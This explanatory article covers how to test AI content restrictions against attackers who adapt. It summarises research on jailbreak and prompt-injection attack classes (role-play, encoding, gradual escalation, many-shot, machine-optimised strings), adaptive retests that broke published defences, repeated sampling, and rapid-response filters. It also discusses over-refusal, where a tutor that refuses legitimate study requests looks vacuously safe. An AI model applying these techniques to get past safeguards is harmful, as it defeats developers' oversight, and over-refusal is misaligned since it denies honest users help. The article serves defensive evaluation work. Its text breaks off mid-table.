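# Testing AI content restrictions against users who adapt, and reporting which attacks were tested

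## What it takes for a content restriction to hold against users who adapt

A content restriction is a limit on what an AI system will say or help with. A general chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a weapon, and a school's tutoring assistant may refuse to give out exam answers. Some users want what the restriction forbids, and when one request fails, they try another. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the forbidden result. Developers try to find jailbreaks before users do through red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers and search for a system's failures. They usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test tasks, on which an attack gets the forbidden result.

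A low attack success rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Many tests are static, meaning that the tester fixed the attacks before examining the system, so they measure only how well the restriction blocks those attacks. A real user can be an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence and to earlier failures, looking for attacks that the test did not include.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which retested twelve published defences with attackers who adapted, distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak the user works against the developer's intent, while in a prompt injection a third party works against the user by planting instructions in material the system reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. Some of the clearest thinking about how to test restrictions comes from research on injection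 and also applies to jailbreaks, but the success rates do not carry over because the attacker's position is different.

### The layers of a restriction, and the price of a refusal

The school's tutor, built on a commercial language model, might have to help with revision without ever giving out the answers to a set exam. Four kinds of measure could enforce this restriction.

Safety training comes first, with the developer adjusting the model on examples and feedback until it tends to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse instructions, tactics and planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still allowing neutral questions about violence for factual, historical or educational reasons. The developer probably hasn't trained the model to protect one school's exam, so the tutor depends more on system instructions,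 which are text that the school or its supplier places ahead of every conversation. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers, such instructions can constrain topic and tone and so reduce the chance of undesired output. They do not rule it out, because the model processes them together with the student's messages and its response depends on both.

The supplier could add a classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as forbidden. Fortune (2025) describes classifiers that stop a prompt before it reaches the main model. Others screen the model's answer, and Kumari, in *Explained*, mentions a kind under development at OpenAI that monitors the model's internal signals while it is still writing. Finally, the supplier can act on users' accounts. OpenAI sends flagged conversations to trained reviewers, bans users who break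 its rules seriously enough, and tries to detect the new accounts they open. For companies that build on its models, it can block an individual user's identifier, but according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the block works only if those companies stop the same person from signing up again.

Only account measures impose a serious penalty for a failed attempt. When training, instructions or a classifier produce a refusal, the student loses one message and a few seconds. She can reword the request, start a fresh conversation, or ask a friend what worked for him. A school would not bar a pupil from its tutoring software for asking for an answer twice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users can sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tests two models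 from the developer Anthropic, starts from the similar premise that single-prompt jailbreaks increasingly fail as models improve, but adversaries who revise their prompts in response to a model's refusals remain a credible threat.

### One tutor, three students

In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) tested language models as maths tutors. They gave the models 240 word problems with the correct solutions, told them to guide the student with hints and never reveal the final answer, and had artificial students try to extract it. A rule flagged any message containing the right number, and a second language model then judged whether the tutor had really given the answer away.

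Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, acted as the tutor with the same instructions in every test, but how often it gave away the answer depended heavily on the attacker. A language model instructed to behave like a cheating student extracted the answer in 4% of conversations. The rate was 46% with prompts drawn at random from a hand-written list, and 70% with a model that the researchers had trained specifically to attack tutors.

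The 4% figure is the one to worry about, because a careless tester would have published it. The first student was bad at cheating, and in 75% of conversations it followed the hints and solved the problem itself. The trained attacker isn't always the strongest, either. Against a smaller tutor, Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 40% for the hand-written list and 52% for prompts that a model had written before the conversation began. To find out what a determined student could do, a tester has to run several attackers and take the worst result for the tutor.

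Two defences greatly reduced leakage. In one, the tutor had to reason about its teaching before replying. In the other, a second model checked each reply for leaks and a third rewrote the ones that failed. Against the trained attacker, these defences cut Qwen2.5-32B's leakage from 70% to 3% and 4%, respectively, but cut the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's only from 82% to 38% and 61%. These are good results, but Zhao and colleagues tested the defended tutors against the same attackers they had used on the undefended ones. The tests therefore don't show how a defended tutor would fare against a student who had studied the defence.

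### Attack classes

Listing jailbreaks by their wording is hopeless, since anyone can reword one. It is more useful to group them into attack classes, each holding the attacks that exploit the same weakness. Five come up again and again, most of them in Kumari's plain account:

- Role-play exploits the way a refusal depends on framing. The user asks the model to answer as a character, and the model treats the request as part of a fiction. A student might cast the tutor as an examiner.
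- Encoding exploits the gap between what a restriction recognises and what the model understands. Coded language, odd spellings and translation can all hide a request from a filter while leaving it legible to the model behind.
- Gradual escalation exploits judgements made one message at a time. The conversation begins with ordinary questions and moves by small steps. Microsoft, which described one such technique in 2024 under the name Crescendo, said it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.
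- Splitting exploits the fact that the parts of a forbidden answer may each be allowed. A student who gets every intermediate step of a calculation can do the last sum herself.
- Machine-optimised text exploits the model's nature as a numerical function. A program searches for strings, often gibberish to a human reader, that make a refusal less likely.

The list is not complete. The artificial students mostly used persuasion or emotional pressure on the tutors, tactics that fit none of the five classes neatly, and Kumari also describes filling the conversation with invented examples of an assistant that complies. For testing, it matters that the class of an attack is separate from the subject of the request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) classifies the two separately, because one mechanism can be used to request every kind of forbidden content and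 one kind of content can be requested through many mechanisms. A thousand test prompts can therefore cover every subject in the school syllabus and still use only one class of attack. Taxonomies, which list attack classes and give rules for assigning attacks to them, are of interest because testers can use them to state which classes they tried.

### Robustness as a worst case

A student who wants the answers needs one method that works. She has no reason to spread her effort evenly over the classes or to keep using one that fails. So the natural definition of robustness is a worst case. For each attack class c, let R_c be the share of tasks on which the restriction survives the best attack from that class. Then

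robustness = the minimum of R_c over all classes c.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, use this formula for prompt injection and point out that testing only some of the classes can make a restriction look stronger than it is, but never weaker. The minimum over part of a list can't be lower than the minimum over the whole list, so the figure is too high unless the test included the weakest class.

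In a real measurement, a judge that mistakes refusals for failures will make the restriction look weaker than it is, and a small sample can err in either direction. The restriction can also look stronger than it is because the tester's best attack may be weaker than the best one available. Damianakis and Psounis cite a case from prompt injection: Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use a single technique. The general attacker could have used the same technique but never developed it far enough.

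The tutor study shows how much the choice of attack class can matter. Averaged over the tutors, students got the answer in 47% of dialogues with emotional pressure and in 74% with invented context, which means making up a reason why the tutor must reveal the answer. A test of emotional pressure alone would have suggested that the tutors held about half the time, although they held only about a quarter of the time against invented context.

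### A patch that works on the test

A patch is a change made to stop a failure that someone has found. Suppose the best role-play attack gets an exam answer out of the school's tutor on 60% of tasks, the best encoding attack on 40% and the best escalation attack on 50%. The supplier's test set has 90 role-play prompts, 10 encoding prompts and no escalation prompts, because those are the attacks that teachers reported. The supplier then patches the tutor by training it on the role-play failures, and the success rate of role-play attacks drops to 2%.

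| | Prompts in the test | Success before the patch | Success after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 90 | 60% | 2% |
| Encoding | 10 | 40% | 40% |
| Escalation | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Rate the test measures | 100 | 58% | 5.8% |
| User who picks the best class | – | 60% | 50% |

Before the patch, the test records 54 role-play successes and 4 encoding successes, a success rate of 58%. Afterwards it records 1.8 and 4, or 5.8%, so the supplier can truthfully announce a tenfold improvement. But the student who picks the best class of attack succeeded on 60% of tasks before the patch and, by switching to escalation, succeeds on 50% after it. By the formula, robustness has risen from 40% to 50%.

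The patch stops almost all role-play attacks, but it only moves the student to her next-best option, escalation. A second patch, against escalation, would move her to encoding, which works 40% of the time. Reporting each class of attack separately would help by showing that 40%, which the average hides. It would still miss escalation, because the test has no escalation prompts.

Even the 50% figure favors the tutor, because it assumes a student sticks to one class of attack. A student who tries all three on each task fails only where all three fail. If success in one class were unrelated to success in another, she would get the answer on about 88% of tasks before the patch (1 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5) and about 71% after it. In practice, the same tasks probably tend to be easy for every class, which would lower those figures, though never below 60% and 50%. She could also combine classes in a single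 message. Damianakis and Psounis report that the median template in curated collections of prompt injections uses two classes.

### Asking again

The most basic adaptation is to send the same request once more. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that draws a refusal now may draw an answer later. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

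1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a restriction, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten attempts and about 63% after a hundred. A user who can automate requests will therefore more likely than not get past a restriction that holds 99% of the time.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, older open-weight model, repeating each one 100 times without changing a word. On a single attempt, none of the 50 succeeded. Over 100 attempts, a language model acting as judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, while an informal reading by hand found one for 42%. A cruder check, which only looked for the absence of refusal phrases, gave 100%, partly because it counted incoherent replies. Repetition also gives a judge more chances to make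 mistakes. If it wrongly counted one refusal in a hundred as a success, it would report at least one success for about 63% of requests even if the model refused every time. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesise that their result is a sign of "probabilistic suppression", in which training has made a behaviour rare without removing it, but a test on one small model cannot settle this.

The formula also leans heavily on independence and on a single p, and both fail in practice.

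The value of p varies from task to task. If the tutor always gives away the answer to one question in a hundred and never gives away the other 99, the average success rate is still 1%, but a hundred attempts per question also yield only 1%. When probabilities differ between tasks, putting the average into the formula therefore overestimates the chance of at least one success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, saw the effect of this variation in experiments on Llama 2 chat models. As they made the model's output more random, the average chance of success on one attempt stayed near 20% over most of the range, while the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose. This happened because more prompts went from almost no chance of success per attempt to a small chance, which adds up over 49 attempts.

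Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn this into a forecasting method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that p follows a beta distribution across tasks, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of tasks on which the restriction still holds after N attempts then shrinks roughly as N^(−α), where α depends on how many tasks have a p close to zero. Suppose the restriction holds on half the tasks after 100 attempts. Under the simple formula, with a single p for every task, it would hold on about 0.1% after 1,000. With α at 0.4, a value that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, it would hold on about 20%. Using 100 attempts per task, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking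 of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, an attack that makes trivial changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated one on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

The attempts are often not independent either, so the formula can understate or overstate a student's chances. If she learns from each refusal, her chance of success per attempt, p, rises, and the formula understates her chances. If the supplier has set the model to give the same reply to the same input, repeating a refused request unchanged will fail again, and the formula overstates them. An account ban caps the number of attempts, k, which may be the best argument for having account measures.

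### Why fixing failures does not add up

Software engineers also patch, and it works rather well for them. When a program crashes on a certain input, an engineer traces the crash to particular lines of code, corrects them, and can often explain why no input will cause that crash again. The correction removes that defect, though others may remain.

A learned restriction has no such lines. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model refuses the examples it sees, and people have to test the model to find out how far the refusal extends beyond those examples. Kumari writes that safety training may not cover every way of framing a request. There is no list of defects, so nobody can say how many remain after one is fixed. Fixing one can also create another. Damianakis and Psounis cite a prompt injection experiment in which researchers trained a model on additional attacks that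 clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

When ordinary engineering can enforce a restriction, it is usually a better choice than relying on the model's learned behaviour. The school could keep the answer key out of the tutor's reach, and role-play cannot extract a document that the model never received. Zhao and colleagues note that some research tutors do limit what the model can see. But a capable model can work out most exam answers for itself, so the school would still have to rely on learned behaviour to stop it from sharing them.

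### The tutor that refuses everything

A tutor that declines every request would get a perfect score on every measure so far, because it leaks nothing under any attack, however many times the student asks. As Maple and colleagues write, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". They also describe a subtler version, in which developers train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. Such a tutor would refuse a history pupil who asks it to play a Roman senator, because her message resembles an attack.

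Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a forbidden one. Even a low rate matters because legitimate requests are so common. Suppose the tutor receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are attempts to get exam answers. If it wrongly refuses 2% of the rest, it turns away 198 legitimate messages, about twice the number of attempts it was meant to stop. Making a classifier stricter generally increases refusals of both forbidden and legitimate requests, so a drop in attack success after a patch could mean that the tutor has become better at telling cheating from studying, or only that it now refuses more requests of every kind.

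The tester also needs a second set of test messages to measure how much help an honest student still gets. These should all be legitimate, and many should be close to what the restriction forbids, such as a pupil checking her own working or asking for help with last year's paper. The tester has to run them on the same version of the system, at the same settings, as the attacks. Zhao and colleagues report 3% leakage but left the quality of the tutors' hints to later work, so they don't report how much the tutors still help honest students, which a school would also want to know.

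## Twelve published defences retested by attackers who adapted

Researchers in image recognition used to test new defences against old attacks, as Zhao and colleagues did with their tutors. An image classifier is a model that labels pictures, and an attacker can often make it mislabel one by altering the pixels slightly. Researchers proposed many defences against such altered images and published good results against known attacks. Other researchers then designed attacks specifically for those defences. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting altered images and showed that an attacker can fool a classifier and its detector at the same time. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues circumvented more defences, which in the words of their title had given "a false sense of security".

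Adaptive testing then spread through the field, according to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), but it is easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the designers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because someone has to study each defence and tune the attack to it.

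Carlini and Florian Tramèr also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second* with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and they presented it at USENIX Security in 2026. They call the testing of language-model defences "strictly worse" than the testing of image defences a decade earlier. Many designers test against a fixed list of old jailbreaks, and others run a standard attack program without adapting it to the defence.

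Defences are harder to test on language models than on image models. For images, a program that needs little compute finds attacks far better than any person could. GCG, the best-known attack-finding program for language models, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to find a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Skilled people still routinely find better attacks than GCG does.

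### The defences and the attackers

The team retested twelve recent defences, which fall into four groups:

- Prompting defences add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts with special symbols, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, and RPO adds a passage that a program has optimised to block harmful requests.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model further on examples of attacks.
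- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are classifiers.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel tests whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading a suspicious text. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model still takes the same actions.

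Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly aimed at stopping users who want forbidden content. The team tested the other ten defences on prompt injection, so most of its results are not about jailbreaks.

How an attacker can search depends on their access to the model. An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can calculate how a change to the input would change the output. An attacker with less access sees either the model's reply and the probabilities behind it or, like an ordinary chatbot user, only the reply.

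The team used four kinds of search that follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores how close each came to the goal, selects the best and adjusts how to produce the next batch. A gradient attack calculates these steps from the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, a second language model proposes the inputs and is trained further, with rewards for those that score well. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of promising inputs and uses a language model to vary them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

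The fourth kind of attacker was human. More than 500 people joined an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They attacked AI agents across 40 challenges and earned more for shorter attacks.

A search of this kind can also learn to exploit the scoring. In the tests of StruQ, where success meant making the defended model print a certain phrase, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defence. The team therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

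### Near zero on the static test

The team tested the two jailbreak defences on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 98% of the requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and the gradient attack succeeded on 96% against RPO.

MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate for the static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office assistant with access to email, files and a calendar. Evolutionary search raised this to 96%. StruQ failed in every case the team tried. The team compares these results with early work on images, where training against a fixed set of attacks did not protect against new ones. Searching for new attacks during training did help, but only against the kinds of attack the search could produce.

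Against Data Sentinel, the attacker could switch the model from its assigned task to another with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Evolutionary search beat MELON 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, without knowledge of how MELON works. With full knowledge, it succeeded 95% of the time, so keeping the check secret added rather little protection.

The team tested two prompting defences on AgentDojo, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. In its summary, it reports success rates as low as 1% for static attacks and above 95% for adaptive ones. The full results depend on the underlying model, and this table gives them for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

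| Defence | Static attack, Gemini | Adaptive search, Gemini | Median queries to first success, Gemini | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |
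| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 58% |

The table omits the static attack's results on GPT-5 Mini because they are all the same. The attack succeeded 0% of the time with each of these defences and with no defence at all. Anyone who added a filter to GPT-5 Mini and ran the static test would have recorded a perfect score and could have wrongly credited the filter.

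GPT-5 Mini is also an exception to the headline result, since the adaptive search reached an attack success rate of only 47% against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching. The team believes a larger budget would raise these rates, which is plausible but untested. The search reached 75% with no defence, so Spotlighting may have helped somewhat on this model, though it made almost no difference on Gemini.

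PIGuard is a partial exception among the filters, as the search succeeded against it 71% of the time on Gemini. But with it in place, the assistant completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Part of PIGuard's apparent strength may therefore come from over-refusal, and the team doubts that the filters would keep their small advantage if tuned to interfere less with legitimate work.

The team warns against ranking all twelve defences by these rates, because it mostly followed each designer's own test procedure and those procedures differ. Even within the table, the Protect AI figures exclude tasks that the filter had made impossible for the attacker, which makes the attack look more successful.

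### People against the program

The team could compare people with the evolutionary search on 29 AgentDojo scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison is a little unfair because the program had one run per scenario, while the crowd could number in the hundreds. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two. So the program was roughly as good as a committed individual, and the crowd was better than either because only one member had to succeed.

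The crowd's average success rate was low. In the challenge with GPT-5 Mini and Prompt Sandwiching, about one submission in 500 worked. Reporting only that average would make the defence look very strong, even though somebody had beaten it. The average is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do, because competitors varied widely in skill and some may have resubmitted the same text repeatedly.

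### From a broken defence to a deployed service

*The Attacker Moves Second* argues that a defence is not robust if it fails against any one of these adaptive searches. This follows from the worst-case definition of robustness. A defence that withstands all of them still hasn't been shown to be robust, because an attack the tester didn't try might break it.

The team deliberately gave its attackers ample computing power. Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy knows the system and has the means to attack it, so that a test measures the defence rather than the limits of the attacker's resources. The team does not consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can beat it in a day. That seems the right standard for a published claim that a mechanism works. A company running a chatbot also needs to know how much effort an attack would take and whether it would notice the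 attack in time, but the retest was not meant to measure either.

The attackers' access to the model matters most for the two jailbreak defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers. The gradient attack on RPO used calculations from inside the model. The reinforcement learning attacks on both defences scored their attempts partly by the probability the model assigned to the forbidden text, which a chatbot does not normally show its users. Nobody attacked either defence in the competition. The success rates near 100% therefore show that attackers could still get the forbidden behaviour despite the defences, but not how long someone with only a chat window would take to get it.

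The search used against the filters also received each filter's confidence score, which showed how close an attempt came to getting through. A deployed filter may show only that it has blocked something. The competitors got through without the scores and without knowing that a defence might be in place, so the attacks don't depend on the scores, though the scores probably made the search faster. The competitors could, however, watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which someone planting text in another person's inbox usually can't do.

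The retest did not simulate account bans. Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before its first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and the model. A quota of a few hundred messages a day would hardly slow that search, but a ban could slow it more. Suppose a service closes an account after five blocked attempts. An attacker who needs 46 attempts, the median for PIGuard on Gemini, would need about ten accounts if the service blocked nearly every attempt. Whether this stops the attacker depends on how easily they can open new accounts.

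*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) makes a similar argument about defences against training a model on another model's answers without permission. Test results for these defences depend heavily on how many queries the tester allows. Real attackers can raise that number by paying for a higher tier or spreading their queries over several accounts.

Banning accounts probably does less to stop prompt injection, because the attacker may not have an account and may be able to practise on a copy of the assistant elsewhere.

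The choice of defences also limits the conclusion. The team left out systems such as CaMeL, which fix the assistant's plan before it reads any outside material, because most of the attacks would have been certain to fail. Such systems suit only some tasks. The twelve also did not include the production classifiers that Anthropic runs on its own models. The team did test some combinations of defences, and they failed against adaptive attacks. With PIGuard in front of the MetaSecAlign model, the static attack succeeded 0% of the time and the adaptive search 64%.

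The team still thinks filters are worth having, since they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. They could be very useful to a school whose pupils mostly copy tricks from one another.

### An adaptive test that was too weak

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues found designers who tested their defences adaptively but not hard enough, and the same problem has now appeared with a jailbreak defence. *JBShield* (2025) describes a defence that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. The defence flags a prompt only when it finds both a signal associated with harmful subjects and another associated with jailbreaks. Across nine attacks and five open-weight models, it cut the attacks' average success rate from 61% to 2%.

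The designers' evaluation was conscientious by the standards of the field. Besides static attacks, they tested three attack programs that they had modified to target the two signals. All three had a success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B, one of the five models, and the highest rate on any model was 18%.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found neither code nor a detailed description of those adaptive attacks, so they built their own against Llama-3-8B. Their early versions show how testing with a partly adapted attack can give misleading results. An attack that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, because the detector caught nearly every prompt it produced. An attack aimed only at the detector reached 50%, but many of the prompts that evaded it still failed to get a harmful answer. An attack that did both reached 53.4%, and it had to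 hide only one signal because the detector needed both to raise an alarm.

A success rate also depends on which requests are counted. The 53.4% covers only the 88 of 100 harmful requests for which the search produced a candidate attack. Over all 100 requests, the attack got past the detector and obtained a harmful answer 47 times. *JBShield* has a second component that adjusts the model's activations to steer it back towards safe behaviour. With that switched on, the attack succeeded on 27 requests, or 30.7% of the 88. When Derya and Sunar recalibrated the defence with more or fewer examples, the attack adapted and its success rate against the detector stayed between 44% and 64%.

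The attackers needed full access to the model and the defence, and they tested only one small model. The retest therefore refutes the 0% as a claim about the mechanism, but it provides little evidence about the risk to a hosted chatbot, whose users can't see its activations.

Derya and Sunar also propose a replacement, which compares activations at several points in the model and flags any prompt whose pattern matches neither ordinary harmless requests nor ordinary harmful ones. Their best adaptive attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took about 13 times as many search steps. That is a large improvement, but the replacement caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR, a program that uses a language model to reword requests fluently, while *JBShield* caught 77%. As with *JBShield*, the same people designed both the defence and the adaptive attacks that failed to break it.

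### The score after the first attempt

An attacker doesn't need access to a model's internals to adapt. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack one another through text alone. They wrote 21 scenarios, most of them about planted instructions or leaked data, such as a coding assistant that must not reveal an earlier user's password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender in every pairing, for a total of 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see what happened in earlier ones, while the defender started each round in a fresh session.

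If Jain and colleagues had counted only the first round, the attack success rate would have been 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds it was 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and it was still rising when the contests ended. (Their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gives a slightly different range, from 8.3% to 19.0%.) *Helpful to a Fault*, by Tarun, Mandal and colleagues, likewise criticises single-turn tests of users seeking illicit help for recording the immediate refusal and missing what the user does next.

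To check whether repetition alone could explain some of this increase, Jain and colleagues ran three scenarios with attackers that could not see their earlier attempts or the replies. With the same limit of 15 attempts, these attackers won 0 of 36 contests, compared with 13 of 36 for attackers that could see the history. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful, and the sample is small enough that the true win rate without history could be nearly 10%. Even so, learning from refusals clearly contributed far more to the increase than repetition did.

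They also recorded the inputs from 62 winning contests and replayed them unchanged, turning successful adaptive attacks into a static test. The replayed inputs worked 67% of the time on the model they came from and 12% of the time on the other two. A developer that tests its model on attacks that broke a competitor's model should therefore expect a low success rate, even if its own model is no stronger.

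In another experiment, which resembles the patch on the school's tutor, they added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust late additions that contradict the main text. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. In two scenarios where the attacker forged someone's authority, successes fell from 23 of 90 to zero. In the scenario with the earlier user's password, successes stayed at 18 of 45 because the paragraph addressed a different weakness.

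Overall rates also hide differences between the models. In a larger repeat of the password scenario, attackers beat Opus in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. When attackers instead forged a change to a paper's review scores, they beat Opus in none of 60 and Gemini in 26. Opus did better overall, so the overall rates would have misled anyone choosing a model to handle passwords.

One of their controls tested whether letting the defender see earlier rounds helps, which a deployed service could do in addition to filtering. On three scenarios, attackers won 57% of contests when the defender started afresh each round, but 31% when it could see the earlier rounds. With attack instructions rewritten for a continuing conversation, the rate was 15%. Each figure comes from 54 contests, so the exact rates are uncertain. A provider gets this benefit only if it can link a user's separate sessions, because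 anyone can start a new conversation without the history.

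## Training filters on examples of new jailbreaks

A filter that attackers eventually get past may still be worth having if the developer can repair it within a day. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole strategy after finding a few examples of it, rather than try to build a filter that never fails. It notes that attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences, such as Circuit Breakers, within hours of release. This approach is more ambitious than the patch to the school's tutor, where the supplier trained the tutor only on the failures it already had.

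### From one jailbreak to a thousand

The developer first has to notice that a jailbreak has worked. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise harmful answers after sending them, but that the check is too slow or too expensive to run while the user waits. In their experiment, a language model judged whether answers were harmful.

The developer then gives the jailbreak to another language model, which summarises the strategy and writes a new jailbreak that uses the same strategy to request something different. Peng and colleagues call this "proliferation". They ran it 1,000 times for each strategy with Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model. Some of the output no longer followed the original strategy.

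Next, the developer trains the filter to tell the jailbreaks from an equal number of ordinary messages. Here the filter was Llama Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta that screens users' messages, and the training data had about 5,000 or 6,000 messages of each kind.

A filter trained on thousands of jailbreaks could start blocking more messages of every kind. The last step is therefore to adjust the threshold, the score above which the filter blocks a message, until the refusal rate on the training data returns to its level before the patch.

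### One example of each strategy

Peng and colleagues tried six jailbreak strategies against three models of the time: GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each strategy, they also prepared a variant that they kept out of the filter's training data.

| Strategy | Attacks in the training data | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A program rewords the request until it works | Adds translation and misspelling |
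| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks for warnings in place of refusals | Adds a second instruction that conflicts with refusing |
| Many-shot | Fills the conversation with examples of compliance | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Escalates gradually | Escalates gradually in encoded text |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |

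With one example of each strategy, the patch cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. If both kinds of attack had originally worked on half of all requests, they would now work on 0.2% and 3.2%, respectively. Both reductions are averages over strategies and models, so they don't show the worst cases.

Much of the filter's improvement came from the generated jailbreaks. When Peng and colleagues trained the filter only on the single examples, repeated many times, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time across the two test sets, compared with 1.3% when they used the full set of generated jailbreaks. Using a stronger model to generate the jailbreaks also helped, though not consistently.

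They measured over-refusal on WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT, and described the increase in refusals as minimal. However, the filter had also trained on WildChat messages, so it could have fit that kind of traffic, and automatic tools had already removed inappropriate messages from the collection. The result therefore gives little information about legitimate requests that resemble attacks, such as the history pupil's request for a Roman senator.

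### Three kinds of generalisation

Suppose a student gets an exam answer by casting the tutor as an examiner, and the supplier trains a filter on her message. The patch could generalise in three ways:

- To rewordings of the same attack. She casts the tutor as an examiner again, in different words or for a different question.
- To new attacks of the same class. She casts the tutor as a character in a play, which is still role-play.
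- To a class never seen. She gives up on role-play and asks for the answer in code or in pieces.

Peng and colleagues tested the first two. All six strategies were in the training data, so the experiment provides no evidence about the third.

A patch can do well on rewordings of known jailbreaks and much worse on variants. As one alternative to the trained filter, Peng and colleagues had a language model write text patterns matching the known jailbreaks. From one example per strategy, these patterns cut the success of the same strategies more than fifteenfold, but they lost far more of their effect on the variants than the trained filter did. Testing only rewordings would have made the two methods look much closer than they were.

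Some of the variants are also less new than they look. The PAIR variant adds translation and misspelling, both of which ReNeLLM already used. The Crescendo variant combines escalation with encoding, and the filter had trained on examples of each. Part of the 93.6% may therefore come from training on the same techniques in differently named attacks.

No one studied the patched filter and then tried to get past it, either. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how rapid response works may be able to design attacks around it.

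### Attacks that the patch left out

In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the third kind. They used AlphaSteer, a defence that shifts a model's activations towards refusal when a message resembles a jailbreak. It learns from examples as filters do, though it is not a filter itself. They trained it on one, two, three and then all six families of attacks, and each time attacked Mistral-7B with all six. The scores below are percentages on StrongREJECT, which measures how harmful the model's answers are, so lower is better.

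| Families in the training data | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | FewShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
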